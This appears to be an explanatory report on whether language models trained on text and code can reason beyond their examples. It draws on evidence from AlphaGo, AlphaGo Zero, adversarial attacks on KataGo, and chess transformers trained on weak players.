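# Can models trained only on text and code learn reasoning that goes beyond their examples? Evidence from Go and from language models

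## The question and the rival explanations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The network is a mathematical function with billions of numbers, called weights, and it learns by adjusting them. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Developers first train these models on an enormous amount of text and code, most of it written by people. Researchers disagree about how such a model reaches a correct answer. Some think it mostly copies and blends what people have already written, while others think it has learned methods that also work on problems nobody has written about.

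Language models are often compared with programs that play the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo started by learning from human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself and became the stronger player. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that language models resemble AlphaGo, and that learning from human text may leave their reasoning at a level that later training cannot easily improve on. Whether the lesson from Go applies to language models depends on what they learn from.

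### How a language model learns

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers take a fixed body of text and code and cut it into tokens. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then nudges the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity it drives down, the loss, is

L(θ) = − Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

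where xₜ is the token at position t, θ stands for the weights, and the sum runs over every position in the data. If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.9, that position adds 0.11 to the loss. If it gave 0.01, the position adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula mentions truth or reasoning, and any regularity that improves the guesses will do. Han and colleagues illustrate the worry with a text full of small sums: a model could learn which characters tend to follow a plus sign and a number without learning to add.

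Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning then usually keeps the same loss but uses a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers or problems with worked solutions. Both stages are imitation because the target at every position is a token already in the data.

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes where the data come from. The model writes something, a reward R scores it, and training maximises the expected reward

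J(θ) = E[R(x)], with x drawn from the model's own output.

The reward may come from human ratings or from a program that checks the answer. Researchers call the second approach RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way. The model wrote several attempts at each question, each consisting of intermediate text (a "chain of thought") followed by a final answer. A program scored the final answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), summarizes the method as the same cycle of generating, evaluating and reinforcing.

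The usual update rule shows how close this is to imitation. It moves the weights in the direction

E[(R(x) − b) ∇ log P(x ; θ)]

where ∇ marks the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest and b is a baseline, for instance the average reward over all the attempts at a question. The log-probability is the one from pretraining, now applied to the model's own text and weighted by how well each attempt did. Kambhampati and colleagues accordingly treat this kind of RL as repeated, selective fine-tuning of a model on its own output. They also point out a dependence that matters later: if every attempt at a question fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

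Today's leading models go through all of these stages, although their makers keep the details secret. TalTech's 2026 lecture *Reasoning in LLMs* describes a typical reasoning model as trained first on next-token prediction over web text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned on long worked solutions. Simon Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of 2025.

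"Trained only on text and code" can mean two things. One is imitation alone, where every target token existed before training began. The other is imitation followed by RL, where the model also learns from text it wrote itself, and the checker supplies information that no document contained, though how much that adds is in dispute. The two can overlap, because a model trained only by imitation can imitate text that came out of RL. Kambhampati and colleagues note that fine-tuning a second model on the checked outputs of an RL-trained one can close most or all of the gap between them.

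### Three explanations of a correct answer

Suppose someone asks a model for 347 + 586 and it answers 933. Its training data may have contained that sum, or a near copy, and the model may be recalling the result. This report calls that explanation "recall of a stored example".

Suppose the same digits stand for numbers in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. The right answer becomes 1044. A model that only recalls would still output 933, which is not a valid base-nine numeral. A model that has learned column addition from one set of pages and number bases from another might combine the two and get 1044, which would be recombination of known procedures. Recombination should work when the procedures are familiar and become less reliable as more of them must be combined, or as one of them becomes rarer in the training data.

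The remaining explanation is that the model has learned a general procedure it can apply to new inputs. It would then treat the base as another input when adding and, apart from slips, would add forty-digit numbers in base thirteen as accurately as three-digit numbers in base ten.

There is no sharp line between recombination and a general procedure. Column addition, for example, is a general procedure that people wrote down, and applying it to new numbers still counts as working out the answer. The practical difference is in where a model fails. A model can also recall one answer and compute the next, so the three explanations are rival accounts of particular answers, not necessarily of a whole model.

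The phrase "beyond the examples seen online" means little until someone specifies how far beyond. Almost any paragraph a model writes is new as a string of words, while a solution to a famous open problem may still use textbook techniques. Problems with changed numbers or names, larger instances, unfamiliar notation, or events later than the training data fall between these extremes. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found several definitions of memorisation in use: word-for-word reproduction of training text, the effect on a prediction of leaving one example out of training, and poor performance on altered versions of familiar questions. A model can count as memorising under one definition but not another. For reasoning tasks, Hong and colleagues use the last definition and treat reasoning and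 memorisation as two ends of a single scale.

### Where the main disputants stand

The best-known sceptical phrase for language models comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021). They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, that the training data contain only forms, and that readers supply any meaning they find in the output.

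That description combines a claim about meaning, which no test score could refute, with a claim about mechanism, which a test score could. Bender had earlier made a testable claim. In 2020, as a commenter on the essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* recalls, she and Alexander Koller held that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model from the same year, could already do such sums. The essay argues that the parrot critique is refuted on some readings and still valid on others. That seems right, because the point about meaning depends on one's philosophy of language, while "haphazardly" now seems wrong. Bender has not withdrawn the description. Her May 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, quotes the 2021 passage again and presents the phrase as one of several attempts to describe these systems vividly.

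Subbarao Kambhampati (2024), a specialist in automated planning, called what language models do "universal approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*. He argued that they rebuild a likely completion word by word from the statistics of their training text, rather than looking it up. He compared them to job candidates asked why manhole covers are round, a question that once revealed something about a candidate's thinking but now mostly reveals who has studied lists of interview questions. To make memorized answers less useful, he renamed the objects and actions in simple block-stacking puzzles. GPT-4's performance collapsed, while conventional planning programs still solved the puzzles easily.

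The results changed when OpenAI released o1, its first model trained with RL to reason at length. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) called it a "quantum improvement", though still far from perfect. GPT-4 had solved one of the 600 renamed puzzles, and an early version of o1 solved 317. Kambhampati and colleagues now described the training as "compiling reasoning into retrieval", meaning that the checker's verdicts gradually shape what the model guesses first. In a July 2026 interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati put the models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

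The thesis risks becoming unfalsifiable, because if training can compile any reasoning into retrieval, then any success will count as retrieval. Kambhampati's prediction about longer problems keeps it testable. He expects a model trained on problems up to some length to become unreliable on longer ones, because in most cases it probably has not learned the underlying algorithm.

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads, The Decoder reports. By this definition, a high score on a practised task is no evidence of intelligence, however hard the task. ARC therefore gives the solver a few examples of an unfamiliar visual rule and asks for the next case. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version in December 2024, after GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%. Chollet acknowledged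 that o3 showed an ability to adapt to novel tasks that was unprecedented among GPT models (quoted in Willison, 2024). A few weeks later, he said that passing the test indicated "non-zero fluid intelligence", something other than pure memorised skill (quoted in Willison, 2025).

He did not extend the concession to pretraining. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, appeared in March 2026. When models failed at it, he said in an interview published by Fast Company Middle East that they were lost because they relied on memorisation and retrieval and had never seen such games.

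That diagnosis lasted about half a year. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose, and 99.9% when the software around it preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56 with an open model whose weights were never trained on the test games. That system tested hypotheses about each game and kept files of the rules it had confirmed or excluded. These results are strong evidence against recall. They do not refute Chollet's definition, because it concerns how a system acquires a skill, and they do not show how much Astra was trained on loosely similar games.

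Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its longtime chief scientist, takes the opposite view. In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. In a public conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that month, he gave the example of a detective novel that names the culprit on its last page, where a reader must have followed the plot to predict the name.

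The argument is strongest when the answer is not stored anywhere, because a model can then lower its loss only by doing something like working the answer out. But the argument describes a very good predictor, and a real model can become quite good without working out such answers. The culprit's name is one token among perhaps a hundred thousand in the book, so a model that masters style and grammar but guesses at the murderer has a barely higher average loss than one that identifies the murderer correctly. Whether training ever gets a model to follow the plot is an empirical question. Sutskever has since sounded more cautious. In November 2025, by then running his own company, he told Patel that current models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He did not retract the claim about understanding, but he conceded a good deal to Chollet.

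### Tests that can separate the explanations

A persuasive chain of thought does not establish how a model reached its answer, so reading one is a poor test of whether the model reasoned. Quanta Magazine describes work from Kambhampati's laboratory in which replacing correct intermediate text with wrong or irrelevant text did not hurt performance on a formal reasoning task. It also describes a New York University study in which rows of dots could replace readable steps. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view, saying that the company's model reasons "like a human would".

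Five other kinds of test do better, because the explanations lead to different expectations about them.

| Test | If the model recalls | If it recombines | If it runs a general procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the form (new names, numbers or notation) | Accuracy collapses | Accuracy falls as unfamiliar pieces accumulate | Accuracy holds, provided the prompt states the new rules |
| Withhold the data | The answer disappears with the example | The answer survives loss of the example but not of the procedures | The answer survives loss of whole families of similar cases |
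| Trace the source | A few documents containing the answer have most of the influence | Many documents that demonstrate the methods share it | Influence is spread thinly, and one mechanism in the weights serves many inputs |
| Change the training | RL helps only where the answer was already stored | RL makes known methods more reliable | RL or self-play can produce methods absent from the human data |
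| Pose a problem nobody has solved | No correct answer | Success where existing methods suffice in a new arrangement | Success also where a step has no close precedent |

None of these settles the question alone. People also stumble over unfamiliar notation, so a modest drop in accuracy after a change of form shows little more than that familiarity helps. A solution to an open problem rules out recall, unless the answer had already appeared in some forgotten paper, but it may fit recombination and a general procedure equally well.

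Anyone running such a test also has to guard against contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Exact copies are fairly easy to find with access to the data, but paraphrases and translations are harder to catch. Even without contamination, a model may have practiced on the test's format. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, which is legitimate and puts none of the scored puzzles into the data, but makes the style of question familiar.

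Results for models that get many tries usually come as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a given problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. The chance passes 50% after 35 attempts. A model that almost always fails on a single try may therefore still produce the solution over many tries, and RL can then find and reinforce it.

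The 2% success rate has to hold for each problem. A model that always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the rest also averages 2%, but its pass@256 is still 2%. Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k. Blind guessing on a question with four options gives a pass@16 of 99%, so the measure is most informative when the answer is hard to guess.

The standard measure of strength in games is the Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player with a lead of D points should average 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and 400 points gives 91%. Elo ratings can therefore show precisely how much stronger a program is than the players whose games it learned from. The ratings must come from the same pool of opponents, because 2,500 on one Go server can mean a quite different strength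 from 2,500 on another.

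## AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero: human games and self-play

Go makes a good test case because its rules decide who has won, so nobody has to judge whether a move that no human would play is good or bad. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying the last empty point next to it (its last "liberty"). A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. No move may recreate an earlier board position. The game ends when both players pass. Players score points for the area they control, White gets extra points for moving second, and the higher score wins.

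A game of Go lasts about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each, which gives a tree of roughly 10³⁶⁰ positions. Dean (2026) argues in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that this scale was the only technical problem with Go. No computer can search the whole tree, and any collection of human games covers only a tiny fraction of it. Almost every position after the opening is new, so a program that only recalled stored positions would stop finding matches within a few dozen moves.

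### How AlphaGo used human games

AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the human's move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. This "policy network" assigns a probability to every legal move. It was trained with the same loss as in language-model pretraining, with board positions in place of text and moves in place of tokens. On positions held out from training, it predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group.

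A copy of the network then went through RL. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The update made all its moves in a won game more likely and all its moves in a lost game less likely. After a day of this, and about 1.3 million games, it won more than 80% of its games against the network that had only imitated people. It also won 85% against Pachi, an open-source program that simulated 100,000 continuations before each move, although the network itself did no searching at all. An earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi. (Dean gives that 11% to AlphaGo's own imitation network, but the 2016 paper gives it to the older system.)

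AlphaGo also needed a way to judge a position without playing the game to its end, so it used a "value network" to estimate who would win. When Silver and colleagues trained this network on the human games, it memorised them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so the network could apparently recognise the game and recall who had won it. To prevent this, the researchers had the RL network play 30 million games against itself and took just one position from each. Trained on these positions, the same kind of network generalised, with errors of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

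During a game, AlphaGo combined these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs had used for about a decade. The search built a small part of the tree of possible continuations. Each simulation started from the current position and followed moves down the tree until it reached a position the search had not yet examined. AlphaGo then estimated who was winning in that position and added the estimate to the running average of every move along the path. The estimate averaged the value network's output with the result of a quick playout, in which a much simpler move-picker finished the game for both sides. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move that the simulations had visited most.

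The policy network directed the simulations towards plausible moves. The imitation version did this better than the RL version, even though the RL version was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on a single best one. So AlphaGo relied on human play to choose which moves to explore, and the RL network helped indirectly, through the games used to train the value network.

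### The match with Lee Sedol and move 37

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

AlphaGo's best-remembered move is move 37 of the second game. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Dean explains that this figure comes from the imitation network, which estimates how likely a strong human is to make each move. AlphaGo chose the move despite this low estimate because its search found that it led to good positions.

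The figure is weaker evidence of superhuman insight than its fame suggests. Google gave the same odds for a human's move, Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game, which won him that game. A low probability shows that a move is unusual among the training examples, and we can tell whether it was good only from the result.

The version of AlphaGo that played Lee had learned from human games and still relied on them to choose which moves to examine. It went beyond those examples by adding RL and search to imitation. Fan Hui, quoted in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, explained move 37 by saying that AlphaGo's decisions are "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play", which isn't quite right for that version. Hassabis sets a higher bar for true originality. An AI would have to invent a game as deep as Go, not just a new strategy within it.

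### The AlphaGo Zero loop

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started from random weights and learned only by playing itself (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, *Nature*, 2017). A single network now did both jobs. Given a position s, it produced a probability p(a) for every move a, and a value v between −1 and +1 estimating how likely the player to move was to win.

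Training repeated the following steps:

1. The program played a game against itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations before every move, which took about 0.4 seconds.
2. For each position it stored how the search had divided its visits among the moves and, once the game was over, who had won.
3. The training procedure adjusted the network to predict both of these, using positions from the latest 500,000 games.
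4. The adjusted network played 400 test games against the best network so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it took over the production of new games.

The search in step 1 keeps some numbers for every move it considers. P is the network's probability for the move, N counts how many simulations have gone through it, and Q is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. At each point in the tree, a simulation takes the move with the highest

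Q(s,a) + k · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

where the sum runs over all moves b in that position, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus. It is large for moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as visits accumulate, so that after many simulations Q matters most.

Suppose k = 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position with three possible moves.

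| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.70 × 10 / 81 = 0.086 | 0.186 |
| B | 0.25 | 18 | 0.05 | 0.25 × 10 / 19 = 0.132 | 0.182 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 × 10 / 3 = 0.167 | 0.467 |

The network gives A by far the highest probability, but the next simulation goes to C because the two simulations that tried C reached good positions. If later simulations reached bad ones, C's average would fall and the search would return to A. If instead C's average settled at 0.28 and the other two averages stayed the same, after 1,600 simulations C would have about 1,400 visits, A about 150 and B about 40. C would then have 88% of the visits, compared with the 5% probability the network gave it.

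AlphaGo's search used a formula of the same form, so a move as improbable as move 37 could be hard for it to find. A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a bonus 1/500 as large as that of an equally visited move with a probability of 5%, so a search may need many simulations before it tries the move at all. AlphaGo Zero's training mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, which gave neglected moves an occasional chance of being tried.

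In step 3, the network learns by reducing the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to move a, and θ is the network's weights. The first term penalises bad predictions of the winner, and the last penalises large weights. The middle term is the imitation loss, except that the target is the search's visit shares instead of a human's move. In the example, this term equals 2.70 for the old network, which gave move C a probability of only 5%, and would fall to 0.43 if the network matched the visit shares exactly.

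AlphaGo Zero therefore learns by imitating a slower, more careful version of itself. Once the network has learned from what the search found, the next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves. This works because the program can use the rules to simulate any sequence of moves without error and to score every finished game correctly. Silver and colleagues list little other built-in knowledge: the legal moves, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. A successor, MuZero (2020), learned to plan without being given the rules.

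### Human games against self-play

The most direct evidence on imitation comes from an experiment in which Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games from KGS. On a separate set of professional games, the human-trained network predicted the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught player was much stronger, and beat the human-trained player after less than 24 hours of self-play.

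So a better model of human moves can be a worse Go player. The imitation loss rewards a network for predicting a human's mistake just as much as for predicting a brilliant move, and it penalises a network that puts its probability on something better. The 49.0% is interesting in its own right. A network that had never seen a human game chose the same move as a professional about half the time, so a good deal of what looks like human tradition in Go must follow from the rules. The self-taught network also predicted the winners of professional games with a smaller error, 0.177 against 0.207. (One sentence of the authors' manuscript has this the wrong way round, but the table of results is clear.)

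The comparison is limited as evidence about human data. The KGS games came from strong amateurs, and the collection used for the 2016 paper held only 160,000 games. AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games in its first three days, and their quality kept improving as it learned. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the number of games, how much from their quality, and how much from whether humans played them.

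After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. It had overtaken AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, whereas AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. But AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design. When Silver and colleagues trained old and new designs on identical data, a more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added roughly another 600. Much of the 100–0 margin may therefore come from engineering unrelated to the use of human games.

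AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent for AlphaGo Zero because it used the same new design and RL method, but it started from human games and kept some hand-made inputs. In January 2017, Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days and 29 million games of self-play, then beat Master 89–11. The two programs differed in more than their starting point, so the human games may not explain the whole gap. Master's results still show that, in Go at least, RL with search can take a program that started from human games far beyond every human player. This is relevant to Han and colleagues' worry about language models that start from human text.

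The Elo ratings below show how strong the networks were on their own and how much strength search added. The first two rows come from the 2016 paper's tournament and the rest from the 2017 paper's. The researchers anchored the 2017 scale to the earlier ratings. Every program had about five seconds per move.

| Player | Training | Search during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's policy network alone | Human moves | No | 1,517 |
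| AlphaGo on one machine | Human moves, then self-play | Yes | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | Self-play | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Human moves, then self-play | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Human moves, then self-play | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human moves, then self-play | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Self-play | Yes | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. That rate is too low to measure directly, but the trained network alone was clearly far weaker than the full program. The question of whether "the network" had become superhuman is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to the network alone or to the network with search.

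At the same time, the network had learned a lot from search. Playing its first guess every time, without searching, it came close to AlphaGo Fan, which had searched using 176 graphics processors, and it rated above Fan Hui, who was at 2,908. It was also about 1,500 points above AlphaGo's human-trained policy network, though part of that gap comes from its larger, newer design. Kambhampati's phrase for RL in language models, "compiling reasoning into retrieval", fits this process fairly well. But the network's first guesses were also good in positions it had never seen, so it was not doing retrieval in the ordinary sense.

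### What self-play found that human games lacked

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of human Go in its first three days. After 3 hours it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner, and after 19 hours its games showed the basics of keeping groups alive and claiming territory. It also found corner sequences that professionals have long treated as standard. At one point it mostly played one of these, an invasion near the corner common in professional games, but it later preferred a variation that Silver and colleagues describe as previously unknown.

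AlphaGo Zero did not always learn Go concepts in the order humans do. A ladder is a chain of forced moves that chases a group diagonally across the board until the group runs out of room. Human beginners learn about ladders almost at once, because the pattern is simple to explain and repeats at every step, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. The original AlphaGo did not need to learn them because its designers supplied an input that marked whether a ladder would work. A person can state the rule for a ladder in a sentence and apply it at any length, while a network that learns from examples has to develop the same ability from many particular ladders.

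DeepMind next applied the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi in a program called AlphaZero (2018). According to Hassabis, it mastered chess within hours, beat the best specialised programs of the time, and found interesting new strategies even though people had long analysed the game with strong programs.

It is harder to show that a program has learned something coherent that people lacked than to call its strategy new. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) tried to show this for AlphaZero's chess network. They looked for patterns of activity in the network that distinguish the lines of play its search chose from the lines it rejected. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and kept it only if it was teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if another network could learn it from examples and then choose better moves in new positions.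 It was novel if it was typical of AlphaZero's games and poorly captured by human ones.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. With only four players and no comparison group, the experiment can't establish how large the effect is, and some of the gain may come from practice with an unfamiliar style of puzzle. But if AlphaZero's moves had been unrelated tricks, studying some should not have helped with others. The result makes it more likely that self-play had found reusable ideas that people could understand but had not put into words.

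It is less certain whether such knowledge has made people better at Go. A 2023 study by Shin and colleagues concluded that superhuman programs had improved human decisions by encouraging novelty. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player who trains with AI, argues that the study's data suggest a minimal effect on human performance.

### A strategy that beats superhuman programs

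KataGo, a free program that learns mainly by self-play, is now among the strongest Go players, human or machine. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but only with a two-stone handicap in his favor (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to a newspaper report on the second game (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). KataGo also had just 20 seconds per move and could not think during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours. He won by avoiding fights and protecting his lead.

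A much weaker player can beat KataGo without a handicap by playing strangely. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to defeat a fixed copy of KataGo. Human amateurs easily beat this program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The attack begins when KataGo surrounds a small group of the attacker's stones. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a large ring. The attacker then slowly encircles the ring from outside, often while playing elsewhere on the board, and takes away its liberties. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, and loses the ring and usually the game. A human looking at the board would notice the danger well before the end.

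People can carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper and a strong amateur player, learned it by studying the program's games. He won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman program in a series reported by the *Financial Times*. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs, so it does not depend on a quirk in one set of weights. Giving KataGo more search helped but did not remove the problem, which makes sense because the search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and the network misjudges the ring in all of them until the capture is within the search's reach.

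KataGo's developers responded by adding hand-made positions with such rings to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others. One was to train KataGo against an attacker, train a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeat this for several rounds. The other was to replace the usual type of network with a transformer, the design behind language models. The usual network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained attacker. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were again variations on encirclement.

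A shortage of examples in self-play can explain the original weakness, but it explains less well why the programs still lost after retraining. Two strong copies of the same program rarely let a huge ring form and then come under attack, so the network gets little practice in judging one. The program could in principle play any legal game, but it trains only on games that its own style of play leads to. After the developers added the missing examples, the retrained programs learned to handle the rings they had seen and then lost to slightly different ones.

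Whether a group is about to die depends on its liberties and on whether it can make two safe spaces, whatever its shape. A player with a fully general procedure would apply this rule to a ring as readily as to a straight line. KataGo seems to have learned something that gives the same answers as the rule across a range of positions wide enough to beat any human in ordinary play, but goes wrong for a family of shapes outside that range. The transformer version also fails, which suggests that the older network design is not the only cause. It is still unclear whether training on much more varied self-play games would produce the general rule or only limit the failures to rarer positions.

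## Models trained only on game records, and whether they can outplay their data

AlphaGo started from human games and then added RL and search, so its victories leave open how far human games alone could have taken it. In an online debate about the limits of language models, one participant asked about the extreme case. Suppose someone trained a transformer on the Go games people had played before 2014, going over them as often as necessary. Could it become superhuman? (The date rules out players who had learned from AlphaGo.)

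That participant thought the model might end up slightly stronger than the best human but not much more, because training rewards it for predicting human play, so it should learn to do that. Another participant disagreed, and thought of a trained model as a store of what all its players know. Each player knows only part of it, and a little tuning might get the model to use everything at once. On this view, the obstacle in Go is a shortage of data. This participant expected a lightly tuned model to be superhuman if it were trained on many more human games of the same standard.

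AlphaGo Master showed that a program trained first on human games can beat everyone if its tuning includes reinforcement learning and search. It is harder to say whether a model can outplay its data without new information about which moves are good. Researchers have tested this in chess, where human games are plentiful.

### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained transformers on games from Lichess, an online chess server, leaving out strong players. One model saw only games between players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. Each model had 50 million weights and learned to predict the next character of a game written in ordinary chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". It received only the moves, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings, and it forfeited the game if it failed to produce a legal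 move in five attempts.

The only tuning was a change of temperature, a setting that controls how a program picks from the probabilities a model gives it. At temperature τ, the program picks option a with probability

p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ p(b)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the options b. At τ = 1, it picks each option exactly as often as the model predicts. As τ falls towards 0, it picks the most probable option almost every time.

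At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a level of about 1,500. The first was therefore about 450 to 500 rating points stronger than the best player it had learned from, which by the Elo formula gives it an expected score of at least 93% against that player. (Lichess uses Glicko-2, a close relative of Elo.) At a temperature of 1, neither model beat its cap, and the model capped at 1,500 did not beat its cap at any temperature.

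Zhang and colleagues estimated these ratings from 300 games per model against three levels of Stockfish, a leading chess program. They had rated those levels by playing them against other bots. The exact ratings are therefore uncertain, but measurement error is unlikely to explain a gap of 450 points.

### Why the most common move can beat every player

At τ = 1, a short proof shows why the models could not do better than their data. Suppose k players each have their own probabilities for every move, and each is equally likely to have supplied the example in any given position. A perfectly trained model then learns the average of their probabilities. If R measures how good the chosen moves are on average, the model scores

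R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

and an average cannot be higher than its largest member. The proof already assumes unlimited data, so the extra human games in the Go thought experiment would not help a model that simply played like its examples.

Lowering the temperature changes the result. An example is a position with 12 plausible moves in which every player finds the best one 45% of the time. In one version, the players' errors are spread evenly over the other 11 moves, 5% each. In the other, players choose the same tempting capture 50% of the time, and the remaining 5% of choices are spread over the other ten moves.

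| Temperature | Best move chosen, scattered errors | Best move chosen, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 99.98% | 37% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

When the players' errors are scattered, the model plays better than anyone it learned from. At low temperature it would find the best move in five such positions in a row every time, while no player would do so more than about 2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the best move only has to be the most common choice. They also prove that a model trained on a single player's games can outplay that player, if the player is perfect apart from occasional random slips.

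When the players share an error, the same setting makes the model worse than every one of them. More games of the same kind would not fix this, because they would only make the estimates of 50% and 45% more precise, and the 50% would still be larger.

The real chess models improved less than the example. The model capped at a rating of 1,000 chose Stockfish's preferred move 22.6% of the time at τ = 1 and 29.6% of the time at τ = 0.001. Its estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, with much larger gains in a few positions. These uneven gains fit the way weak players often play, making sensible moves for a while and then losing the game to one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move is usually not a blunder.

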